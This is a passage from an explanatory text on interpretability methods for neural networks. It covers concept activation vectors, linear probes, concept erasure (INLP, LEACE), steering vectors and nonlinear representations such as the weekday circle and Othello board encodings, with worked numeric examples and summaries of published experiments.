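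### Why the layers disagree, and whether to align them

The disagreement comes from the vectors, and a short calculation shows why. Write J for the derivative of f at a given photo, so that a small step v₁ in the earlier layer becomes the step Jv₁ in the later one. By the chain rule,

sensitivity along v₁ in the earlier layer = sensitivity along Jv₁ in the later layer

If an analyst carried the vector from one layer to the next in this way, every photo would have the same sensitivity in both layers, so the TCAV scores would be equal. The scores can differ only because the layers' separately trained vectors don't correspond to each other. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the vectors represent different components of the same concept, since later layers tend to represent more complex things.

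The calculation is also a reason for caution about methods that align vectors across layers. Forcing the vectors to correspond can make their scores agree, but that agreement comes from the method, so it isn't independent evidence. If the original vector also responds to grass, the aligned vectors will respond to grass in every layer.

Even agreement between separately trained vectors can be misleading. In the melanoma network, the scores for many medical concepts were consistent across layers, but Nicolson and colleagues rejected these vectors because they probably didn't represent the intended concepts. Their advice to test several layers is sensible, though it mainly protects against relying on an unusual layer.

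Replacing the classifier doesn't help with strict consistency across layers, because the condition depends on the network between the layers, not on the method used to find the vectors. Mean-difference vectors, steering vectors and sparse autoencoder directions all have the same problem. A nonlinear concept function can have a different gradient for each input, so in principle it could follow the change from one layer to the next. But functions trained separately at each layer won't necessarily correspond.

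### Where in the picture the concept appears

Many image networks keep a separate set of activations for each position in a grid. A CAV for such a layer has a weight for every feature at every position, so it can represent "stripes on the left" instead of "stripes". Nicolson and colleagues call a vector spatially dependent if its dot product with an image's activations is higher when the concept is in one location than when it is in another.

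They detect this with spatial norms, which they compute by arranging the vector's entries back into the grid and taking the length of the part at each position. If one part is much longer than the others, that position contributes most to the dot product.

Suppose a layer has two positions, left and right, with two activations each. Stripes at a position add (0.6, 0.8) to the activations there. The stripes are on the left in 90% of the striped photos and on the right in the other 10%. The negatives contain no stripes. If everything else averages out, the mean-difference vector is (0.54, 0.72) on the left and (0.06, 0.08) on the right, so the spatial norms are 0.9 and 0.1.

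Suppose that the zebra output falls by 1 when stripes appear on the left and rises by 2 when they appear on the right. The conceptual sensitivity is −1 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1 = −0.7 for every photo, so the TCAV score is 0. If the stripes had appeared on each side equally often, both norms would be 0.5, the sensitivity would be 0.5, and the score would be 1. Position is a confound here, so mean-difference vectors inherit the problem just as they do with grass.

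Nicolson and colleagues restricted stripes to one side of the Elements pictures and greyed out either the middle or the edges of striped photos. The CAVs' spatial norms were largest roughly where the stripes were. When the stripes could appear anywhere, the norms were even on average, but single CAVs could still be uneven by chance. So an analyst who trains only one CAV may get a spatially dependent vector even from balanced photos.

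When a concept vector differs across positions, the difference affects its TCAV score only if the network's output also treats those positions differently. Such vectors are therefore useful for testing whether the output depends on position. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the vectors for stripes and triangles on the left had high TCAV scores, while those for stripes and triangles on the right often didn't differ significantly from the null. This is correct, because the class depends on position.

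### Balancing or removing position

One remedy is to balance where the concept appears in the examples. In the melanoma network, the vector for "dark borders" (blacked-out strips at the edge of an image) responded mainly to the top of the image. Randomly flipping the training images made the probe more accurate, and more layers passed the significance test. But the spatial norms became only slightly more even, which suggests that the network itself represents dark borders differently at different edges.

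Pooling, which Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used to improve their probes, removes the dependence on position completely, because it makes the spatial norms equal by construction. However, a pooled probe can't distinguish a network that responds to stripes only on the left from one that responds to them anywhere. A concept region fitted to unpooled activations would probably also depend on position, since its classifier is trained on examples with the same difference in position.

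Much less is known about transformers. Nicolson and colleagues report preliminary evidence that spatially dependent CAVs can exist in them too, but spatial norms can't be used to show this dependence in transformers. In a language model, the positions are tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token has its own activations. An analyst has to choose which activations to use, such as those of the last token or an average over the whole text. An analyst who computes a steering vector at the last token and adds it at every token also assumes that the direction has the same effect at each position.

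## Whether the network uses the direction a probe finds

Even if a probe can predict from a language model's activations whether a film review is positive, the model may not use that information when it writes its next word. To find out, researchers remove a concept vector from the activations, or add more of it, and see how the output changes. Mean-difference vectors do better than a probe's weights in both tests. But a vector can pass a test even if the network doesn't normally use it.

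### Information the network doesn't need

Belinkov attributes the problem to the order of training. Researchers train the probe after the network, using only activations and concept labels, so the probe's training does not involve the network's output.

He, Ravichander and Hovy trained models on data in which every example had the same value of a linguistic property, so the property was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations.

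Probes can also memorise labels. Hewitt and Liang tested this by giving words random labels, which nonlinear probes learned well. Linear probes tended to do much worse on the random labels than on real ones, so memorisation explains less of the linear probes' accuracy.

### What a derivative adds

The TCAV score is computed from conceptual sensitivity, which, unlike probe accuracy, depends on how the network's output changes along a direction. If the later layers don't use the direction, the sensitivity is zero, however accurate the probe was.

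The test covers only a very small step, though. Suppose a model's output for "positive review" equals a₁ when a₁ is below 1, and stays at 1 above that. For a glowing review with a₁ = 3, a small step doesn't change the output, so the sensitivity is zero. But lowering a₁ to 0 would lower the output by 1, so the model relies on a₁ for this review.

A larger intervention would fix this, but it wouldn't correct a wrong vector. If a CAV for "striped" partly points towards grass, a step of any size will partly test the network's sensitivity to grass.

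### Removing a direction

To remove a direction v of length 1, one subtracts the activations' component along it:

a′ = a − (v · a) v

Afterwards v · a′ is zero for every input, so a probe with the weights v can no longer tell any two inputs apart. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this into a test of use:

1. Train a linear probe to predict a property from the activations.
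2. Remove the probe's weight vector with the formula above. If the property has several classes, remove one vector for each.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until its accuracy is within one percentage point of always guessing the most common class.
4. Pass the altered activations on to the rest of the model and measure its accuracy at its own task.

Steps 1 to 3 are called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. Because almost any change to the activations can lower the model's accuracy, Elazar and colleagues added two controls. They removed the same number of random directions, and they gave the model back the correct value of the property to see whether its accuracy recovered.

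They applied the test to the last layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words from the words around them. BERT started with an accuracy of 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
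| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probe detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing this information did not hurt the network's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much removing the property hurt performance.

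Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer needs them in the last one. The result also depends on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict, as it could in the table. When they hid the word, removing one phrase property lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing the other lowered it to 56.2%. Both drops were slightly larger than those from random removal.

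Belinkov contrasts these findings with an experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a probe's gradient to adjust a language model's activations. The model got better at making verbs agree with their subjects, so the researchers concluded that probes can find features a model uses. Both conclusions can be right because they concern different properties.

The first row is much weaker evidence. BERT has 768 activations per word at each layer, so removing 738 directions leaves very little, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage.

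### Why removing a probe's weights goes wrong

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can rely on an unrelated feature even when the concept's own features separate the examples perfectly. A support vector machine maximises the gap between the two classes, and an unrelated feature can widen that gap if it separates the examples closest to the boundary.

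Suppose a₁ represents the sentiment of a review and a₂ its politeness, and an analyst wants to remove politeness:

| Review | Activations | After removing the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Polite, positive | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Polite, negative | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Rude, positive | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |
| Rude, negative | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |

Here a₂ alone separates polite reviews from rude ones, and sentiment is balanced across the two groups. But of the two reviews closest to the boundary, the polite one is positive and the rude one is negative. The support vector machine therefore gives both activations the same weight, which widens the gap between the groups from 2 to 2.8.

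A sentiment classifier that only checks whether a₁ is positive classifies all four reviews correctly before the removal. Afterwards, it can't classify two of them, because their activations have become (0, 0). The removal changes a₁ to (a₁ − a₂)/2, so the classifier's output now depends on politeness, which didn't affect it before. An analyst who saw the accuracy drop would wrongly conclude that the classifier had always used politeness.

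The mean-difference vector avoids the mistake in this example. The polite reviews average (0, 2) and the rude ones (0, −2), so the difference points exactly along a₂. Removing that direction leaves the sentiment unchanged.

Kumar and colleagues ran the same kind of check on trained classifiers. They trained each classifier only on examples with one value of a concept. This kept the classifier from learning the concept, so removing the concept should have had no effect. One classifier detected number words in a sentence, and the concept to remove was the sentence's length. INLP eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to 50%, which is chance. On real texts, the accuracy of a classifier that judged whether two sentences contradict each other also fell to chance when the concept was the presence of negation words, unless the task and the concept were uncorrelated.

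Stopping INLP early doesn't solve this. Kumar and colleagues tested a version of the number-word task where the two labels agreed in 80% of the examples. By the time the classifier's accuracy began to drop, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

Noise can also make INLP remove more than the concept, even if the probe finds the best possible boundary. In the earlier example with stripes and brightness, stripes moved the activations along (1, 0), but the classifier's weights pointed along (1, −0.8). Removing the weights' direction from the activations leaves only the perpendicular direction, (0.8, 1), and the averages of striped and random photos still differ along it. A new probe would be about 59% accurate, so INLP would remove this direction too, leaving nothing. Removing (1, 0) instead would take one round and preserve a₂. This helps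 explain why INLP needs so many rounds on real activations.

### A repair based on averages

Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same average activations. Hiding a concept from every linear classifier therefore requires removing the differences between these averages. One half of the proof relies on the usual loss functions being convex, which means that replacing every input with its class average can't increase a linear classifier's expected loss. If all the averages are the same, this replacement makes the inputs identical, so a constant guess does as well as any other classifier.

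To erase a concept from a linear classifier's view, one therefore has to remove the difference between the averages. Applying the projection formula to the mean-difference vector does this, but it may change the activations more than necessary. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the smallest change that works, measured by the average squared distance. For a yes-or-no concept, the formula simplifies to

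a′ = a − d × [w · (a − μ)] ÷ [w · d], with w = Σ⁻¹ d

Here d is the mean difference, μ is the average of all the activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. The formula combines the filter and the pattern from the earlier section. The filter w estimates how much of the concept an input contains, and the pattern d determines the direction of the correction.

In the example with stripes and brightness, ordinary projection along (1, 0) sets a₁ to zero for every photo. LEACE instead replaces a₁ with the value predicted from a₂, which keeps some of the information about brightness. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two methods agree if the activations have an average of zero and vary equally and independently.

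*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats part of the BERT experiment with all three methods. The table gives word-prediction accuracy after removal and, in brackets, accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe weights (INLP) | Mean difference | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
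| Grammatical relation | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less damage than random removal, so it gave no evidence that BERT uses them. The other methods removed at most 45 directions, compared with up to 779 for INLP, and did far more damage than random removal. So BERT seems to use grammatical information, but much less than the original numbers suggested. For grammatical relations, the original drop was 85 percentage points, compared with 15 using the mean difference and 7 using LEACE.

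The layer where a concept seems to matter most can also depend on the method used to remove it. When Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. Linear probes for parts of speech work best in earlier layers.

Erasing linear information about parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B, another language model, with LEACE raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. A similar method that ignores correlations between activations raised it to 3.24. Removing random directions had no visible effect. Both methods erase all linear information about a concept, yet their estimates of how much the model needs it can differ by more than a factor of two.

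### What LEACE leaves unsolved

LEACE still depends on the examples, so it inherits the problem with confounds. Suppose sentiment (a₁) and politeness (a₂) are each 1 or −1, half the reviews are positive, and the two values agree in 80% of reviews. The mean difference between polite and rude reviews is (1.2, 2). When LEACE erases politeness, it also changes the sentiment value, turning (a₁, a₂) into (a₁ − 0.6a₂, 0).

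A classifier that uses only a₁ still labels every review correctly. But its output, which was 1 for both polite and rude positive reviews, is now 0.4 for a polite one and 1.6 for a rude one. The classifier now responds to politeness, just as the classifiers in Kumar and colleagues' experiments started to respond to sentence length.

This side effect is hard to avoid because positive sentiment predicts politeness in these reviews, and a method that hides politeness from every linear classifier has to weaken that link. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), a variant called SPLINCE reduces the damage by preserving the covariance between the activations and the main task's label.

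LEACE also equalises the averages only over the whole dataset. Suppose politeness raises an activation by 1 in positive reviews and lowers it by 1 in negative ones. If polite and rude reviews are each half positive and half negative, their overall averages are the same, and LEACE changes nothing. A probe trained only on positive reviews could still detect politeness.

Something similar may have happened when Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. They measured how much more often a classifier recognised people's professions for one gender than for the other. Removing gender reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the altered activations, the gap rose to 0.158.

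The guarantee that a concept has been removed covers only linear classifiers. A network's later layers are usually nonlinear and may still be able to recover the concept, so the network may use it even if removing it this way doesn't change the output.

### Adding a direction

Steering adds a vector instead of removing one:

a′ = a + αv

where α sets the strength. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested whether vectors that are good at detecting a concept are also good at producing it. They used two sizes of the language model Gemma 2, two layers of each and 500 concepts per layer. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that contained it, and Gemma wrote 72 ordinary responses.

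The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. To make the test harder, some texts used a word related to the concept, but in a different sense.

To test steering, Wu and colleagues added each vector while Gemma responded to ten ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. They tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half.

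| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Probe weights | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, direction chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, direction chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The probe and the mean difference detect concepts equally well, but the mean difference scores more than twice as high at steering. This fits the distinction between filters and patterns, since adding a concept requires a pattern. But Wu and colleagues didn't compare the vectors with a known direction, so the result doesn't prove that explanation. They also scaled each vector's step by the largest detection score it gave, so the methods didn't all steer at the same strengths.

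The sparse autoencoder rows also show that better detection needn't mean better steering, since choosing the direction with labelled examples improved detection a lot but made steering slightly worse. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the low ranking of sparse autoencoders. It argues from tests with the larger Gemma model and topics from Stack Exchange forums that they can outperform simple baselines.

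All the supervised methods share a confound. GPT-4o-mini generated the texts with the concept and Gemma generated the ordinary ones, so a vector may partly encode differences between the two models' writing. A classifier that used only word counts reached 0.914 on detection. The comparison between the probe and the mean difference is still fair, because both used the same texts.

Steering worked poorly overall. Asking the model for the concept in the prompt scored almost four times as high as steering with the mean difference. With every method, stronger steering also made the model worse at following instructions. Wu and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier findings, including those of a 2024 Anthropic study that steered a model's features to reduce social biases.

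ReFT-r1 also uses a single direction, but it is trained both to detect the concept and to make the model produce suitable text. Its much higher score shows that the mean difference is far from the best direction for steering.

### When steering is unreliable

An average score can hide large differences between inputs. In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun cites earlier work in which steering had no effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others. He studied 36 datasets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. Like Panickssery and colleagues, he computed the steering vectors by averaging activation differences.

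Two measurements predicted which behaviours he could steer reliably. One was the cosine similarity between the individual activation differences and their average, the steering vector. Suppose the differences are (3, 1) and (3, −1) for one behaviour, and (1, 3) and (1, −3) for another. Both averages point along (1, 0), but the cosine similarity with the average is 0.95 for the first behaviour and 0.32 for the second. The other was how well the positive and negative examples separated along the steering vector.

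Both can be computed before steering, so they are useful warnings. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction is a poor approximation of the behaviour. That is plausible, but low agreement could also come from noise. If the two prompts in each pair also differ in topic, the difference vectors will point in many directions even if a single direction represents the behaviour.

Braun also computed vectors from seven types of prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well. At most one of them can be *the* direction of the behaviour, so successful steering doesn't show that a vector is that direction.

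If a network's output depends only on the first of three activations, adding either (0.6, 0.8, 0) or (0.6, 0, 0.8) to the activations raises the output by the same amount. The two vectors are 69 degrees apart, and the larger component of each has no effect on the output.

### Checking a probe by steering

*Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) combined probes and steering in LLaVA-Next, a model that answers questions about images. The model turns an image into tokens that a language model processes together with the text. Linear probes on the image tokens recognised the object in the picture about as well as classifiers built on dedicated image models.

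To test whether the model uses this information, Rajaram and colleagues computed mean-difference vectors for 50 random pairs of object classes. They added each vector to all the image tokens and asked the model questions about the picture. Adding the vectors in the early and middle layers moved the answers towards the new class. When they steered the model towards "pizza" on a picture of hay bales on a farm, it described a picnic, keeping the outdoor setting.

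Steering had less effect in later layers, apparently because the model had already passed the image information to the text tokens. Setting all the image tokens to zero after layer 12 hardly affected the coherence of the answers, though coherence is an imperfect measure because a fluent answer can still describe the wrong object. Yet probes on the image tokens remained accurate in later layers, so they were detecting information that the model no longer seemed to use.

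Rajaram and colleagues also tried steering vectors computed from class names instead of images. These worked no better than random vectors, so an analyst can't assume that a concept has the same direction in text and in images, even within one model.

The successful tests support the claim that the model uses information about object classes, but they don't show that it uses the probes' own vectors. Rajaram and colleagues steered with differences between averages, so a probe's weights could still point in a different direction.

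### What successful steering can show

If adding a vector to the activations reliably produces the intended concept, and adding random vectors of the same length doesn't, later layers must respond to that vector in a specific way, which a probe's accuracy can't show. But the vector may differ from anything the network uses on ordinary inputs, because adding a large vector can push the activations outside their normal range.

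Suppose a model's output for "positive review" is

a₁ + 10 × max(0, a₂ − 3)

and a₂ stays between 0 and 1 for ordinary text. The second term is then always zero, so only a₁ matters. Adding 5 to a₂ raises the output by 20 to 30, which looks like excellent steering. But the conceptual sensitivity along a₂ is zero for every ordinary text, and removing a₂ would change nothing.

Failed steering is also ambiguous, because the vector may be wrong, the strength may be unsuitable, or the network may have already used the information in an earlier layer, as LLaVA-Next seems to do.

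The case that the network uses a vector is much stronger if the vector passes both tests than if it passes only one. Removing it should do more damage than removing a random direction, and adding it should work at strengths that keep the activations in their normal range. A vector can still pass both tests because of a confound. If a "politeness" vector partly represents sentiment and the network uses sentiment, removing the vector will do damage and adding it will change the output, whether or not the network uses politeness.

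## Concepts that are not a single direction

Some concepts have no single direction, and others have one that captures only part of the concept or stops working when the context changes. Better examples, a better estimator and a check that the network uses the vector help only if there is a direction to find.

### Stripes that cancel out

Crabbé and van der Schaar illustrate the problem with a classifier for tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Training makes the output classes linearly separable in the final layer, but it does not necessarily do the same for a concept such as stripes, which tigers and zebras share.

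To put numbers on this, suppose the layer has two activations and the photos of each animal cluster around one point:

| Animal | Activations | Output for this animal |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger (striped) | (1, 1) | a₁ + a₂ |
| Zebra (striped) | (−1, −1) | −a₁ − a₂ |
| Lion | (1, −1) | a₁ − a₂ |
| Cow | (−1, 1) | −a₁ + a₂ |

At each point, the right animal's output is 2 and the others are at most 0, so the network classifies every animal correctly. But no linear classifier can detect stripes. Its score, w · a + b, would have to be positive for tigers and zebras and negative for lions and cows. The tiger and zebra points are opposite each other, so their scores add up to 2b, and b would have to be positive. The lion and cow points are also opposite each other, so b would also have to be negative. That is impossible, so a linear classifier gets at most three of the four animals right.

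The mean-difference vector fails too. The striped animals and the others both average (0, 0), so the difference is zero. More photos would only bring the estimate closer to zero.

In practice, the sample is rarely this balanced. If 60% of the striped photos show tigers, and lions and cows are equally common, the mean difference is (0.2, 0.2), which points towards the tigers. With 40% tigers, it is (−0.2, −0.2), which points towards the zebras. The gradient of the zebra output is (−1, −1), so the TCAV score of "striped" for zebras is 0 with the first set of photos and 1 with the second.

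Comparing similar animals shows what went wrong. Tigers differ from lions by (0, 2), while zebras differ from cows by (0, −2). The direction for stripes among the cats is the opposite of the one among the hoofed animals, so the two cancel out.

This example is hypothetical, and such cases are less likely in a wide layer. By Cover's formula, a flat boundary can separate four points in any way if they don't all lie in one plane. If the layer had a third activation that was 1 for striped animals and −1 for the others, the mean difference would be (0, 0, 2), a direction that separates the two groups. The example shows that a concept can lack a direction, but one has to look at trained networks to find out whether this happens.

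### Days on a circle

The best-known evidence comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues, who searched language models for features that need more than one dimension (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024 preprint, ICLR 2025). They counted a feature only if no rotation of the axes splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months each formed a circle in calendar order.

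Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle with radius 1. The table shows each day's position along the direction of Monday and along the perpendicular direction.

| Day | Along Monday's direction | Along the perpendicular |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
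| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Monday's direction works for detecting Monday, which has the highest value along it. But Tuesday and Sunday have the same value, so the direction captures only part of the concept "day of the week". Two directions together are enough to identify every day.

No single direction can represent the concept "one day later". Seven steps lead from Monday back to Monday, so a vector that moved every day to the next would have to be zero. The differences between each day and the next also average to exactly zero. This is true for any arrangement of the seven points, not only a circle.

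Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circle. They asked questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 such questions correctly, and 143 of 144 about months. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right even though it has the circles, so having a circle doesn't mean that a model can calculate with it. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the researchers intervened as follows:

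1. Take the activations at the word for the day and fit a linear map from them to a circle.
2. Replace the day's point on the circle with that of another day.
3. Set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the questions.
4. Measure how far the output shifts towards the answer that would be right for the new day.

In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing all the layer's activations with those for the other day. This is good evidence that the plane contains the information these models use to identify the day.

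The models don't necessarily find the answer by moving around the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) found that a related model, Llama-3.1-8B, works out which month is six months after August by first adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 into February. When the researchers transferred part of the activations from month questions into ordinary sums, the model gave the number they predicted, such as 14, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases. It never answered with a month.

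This finding limits the role of the month circle, but Llama still uses more than a single direction. It represents the sum itself on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and combines them to identify the number.

### Between Monday and Tuesday

Researchers have extended the circle to representation manifolds, which are curved lines or surfaces in activation space whose points stand for different values of a concept. If the whole circle of days is meaningful, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday should stand for something, such as late on Monday. Engels and colleagues found that adding the phrase "very late" to a day moved the activations towards the next day. Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) steered a model along a curve through the seven days and saw its answers change smoothly.

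Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, dispute the continuous interpretation. Steering near the output did change Llama-3.1-8B's predictions smoothly, but steering in an early layer changed them in steps, with little effect near each day and rapid changes in between. Two further tests looked for something that the points in between could represent:

- **Time of day:** clock times moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Steering halfway to a neighbouring day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same length along a separate early-to-late direction changed it by one to two hours.
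- **Uncertainty:** when a sentence said that a flight usually left on one day and sometimes on another, the activations moved towards the centre of the circle and stayed close to the line from the centre to one of the days.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model represents the days of the week as seven separate states arranged in a circle. This is fairly favorable to single directions, since each day seems to have its own direction, along which the activations reflect how certain the day is, and time of day varies mostly along another direction. But representing how the days relate to each other still takes two dimensions.

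However, weekdays are discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently. Gupta and colleagues also say more work is needed to establish whether the low sensitivity they found near each day reliably marks the states a model normally uses.

They also analysed more than 30,000 excerpts from web pages and found that the text before a weekday shifts the activations for all seven days together. The typical spread for a single day was 0.65 times the circle's radius, not much less than the distance between neighbouring days. Removing the shared shift reduced the spread to 0.23 times the radius. A classifier with a fixed offset could therefore mistake one day for another in some contexts, although the differences between the days stay roughly the same.

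### Directions that reverse during a conversation

Context can do more than shift all the points together. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Google's language model Gemma 3 27B to tell factual answers from false ones. They paired yes-or-no questions with both answers and measured how much higher the probe scored the factual answer than the false one.

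The probe cleanly separated true answers from false ones when there was no earlier conversation. But when the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers, the false answers scored higher. The probe might have learned which answer the model was supposed to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained it on examples from both situations, which produced a direction that worked in both.

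They then replayed longer conversations, including one in which the model appeared to claim spiritual powers. Scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but scores for questions about the conversation's topic reversed. When the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the scores switched back and forth with the role. Science-fiction stories had much less effect.

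These results show that a direction can work in one context and fail in another. A direction that tracks the truth throughout may still exist, because the researchers tested only the directions their methods found, in a small number of conversations. The model's own accuracy on questions about chakras, the topic of the spiritual conversation, also fell from 78% to 0%. The probe may therefore have detected what the model would say in its current role, which usually matches the facts. If so, the role is a confound, and better examples might produce a better vector.

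Replacing the probe with another way of finding one direction didn't solve the problem. Lampinen and colleagues also tried contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction without true/false labels. On questions about the topic of a long conversation, it usually did worse than chance.

They found the same kind of reversal in steering, where adding a vector could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. But they steered at different text positions from the ones they probed, so the steering experiment doesn't test whether the model uses the factuality direction.

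### The wrong label

The best defence of single directions is that researchers may have been looking for the wrong concept, and the clearest case is the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves. It learned to predict legal moves without being shown a board. They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. The linear probes' error never fell below 20%, while nonlinear probes got it down to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

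In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same model and found that linear probes did far better when the discs were labelled "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was, instead of black and white. Their best accuracy was 99.6%, slightly above the 98.7% of the best nonlinear probe for black and white. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracy with the "mine" and "yours" labels.

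The stripes example explains why the labels matter so much. Suppose a₁ is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", while a₂ is 1 if it's Black's turn and −1 if it's White's:

| Activations | Whose disc | Whose turn | Colour | Animal at the same point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | mine | Black | black | tiger (striped) |
| (−1, −1) | yours | White | black | zebra (striped) |
| (1, −1) | mine | White | white | lion |
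| (−1, 1) | yours | Black | white | cow |

Black discs are in the same positions as the striped animals, so no linear classifier can detect them. But "mine" has the direction (1, 0), which separates cats from hoofed animals in the animal example. An analyst who had tested "cat" instead of "striped" would have found a perfect concept vector.

The linear probes' best accuracy for black and white was 75%, which fits this explanation. About half the squares are empty on average, so a probe that identified every empty square and picked the colour of each disc at random would be right about 75% of the time.

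The new directions could also be used to change the model's predictions. Nanda and colleagues added them to the activations to change the owner of a disc, then compared the predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors was 2.72 without the intervention and 0.10 with it, compared with 0.12 for the more complicated method based on a nonlinear probe.

So a failed linear probe is weak evidence that a network's code is nonlinear, because a different label might have worked. This defence is hard to refute, since an analyst can never try every label, but it is convincing when someone finds a better label and tests it, as Nanda and colleagues did. Even then, the analyst has no vector for "black", because getting a disc's colour requires combining its owner with the player whose turn it is, and that step is nonlinear.

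### Several directions instead of one

Another defence of linearity is to allow a concept more than one direction. Engels and colleagues themselves describe their circles as linear in this broader sense, because each lies in a flat, low-dimensional subspace. They found few other interpretable multidimensional features, so such features may be uncommon, although they say their search could have missed some.

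Feucht and colleagues provide good evidence that some concepts occupy a subspace with several dimensions. They looked for one subspace that contained the starting month in a question and another that contained the number of months to add. Transferring the contents of only one subspace from one question to another changed the answer as predicted in more than 95% of cases at the best layer. The subspaces for days and months had eight dimensions, and those for hours had 16. These were the largest sizes they tried for each task, so the information may occupy more dimensions.

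A subspace contains the information, but an analyst still has to know how to interpret the points in it. A linear classifier can pick out any single day within the plane of the weekday circle, but it can't detect stripes in the stripes example, where the subspace is the whole plane. A subspace also doesn't specify which direction adds a concept, so an analyst has to choose a direction within it to get a TCAV score or a steering vector.

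### A code based on size

Neither defence covers a case found in small recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a single list of activations as its memory. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols.

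The smallest networks seemed to store a symbol's position by its size. In a simplified version with two symbols, A adds (1, 0) to the memory and B adds (0, 1), but the second symbol counts only a tenth as much as the first:

| Sequence | Memory |
|---|---|
| B, B | (0, 1.1) |
| B, A | (0.1, 1) |
| A, B | (1, 0.1) |
| A, A | (1.1, 0) |

The mean-difference vector is (1, −1) for "the first symbol is A" and (0.1, −0.1) for "the second symbol is A". The two vectors are identical when scaled to length 1, so one vector stands for two concepts. A linear classifier also cannot detect whether the second symbol is A, because the four points lie on one line and the correct answers along it, in the order of the table, are no, yes, no, yes.

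Csordás and colleagues compared three explanations: a separate subspace for each symbol's position, a separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols, and the code based on size. To test each one, they replaced one or more symbols in a network's memory and checked whether the network then repeated the expected sequence.

| Activations in the network | Subspace for each position | Subspace for each pair | Code based on size |
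|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
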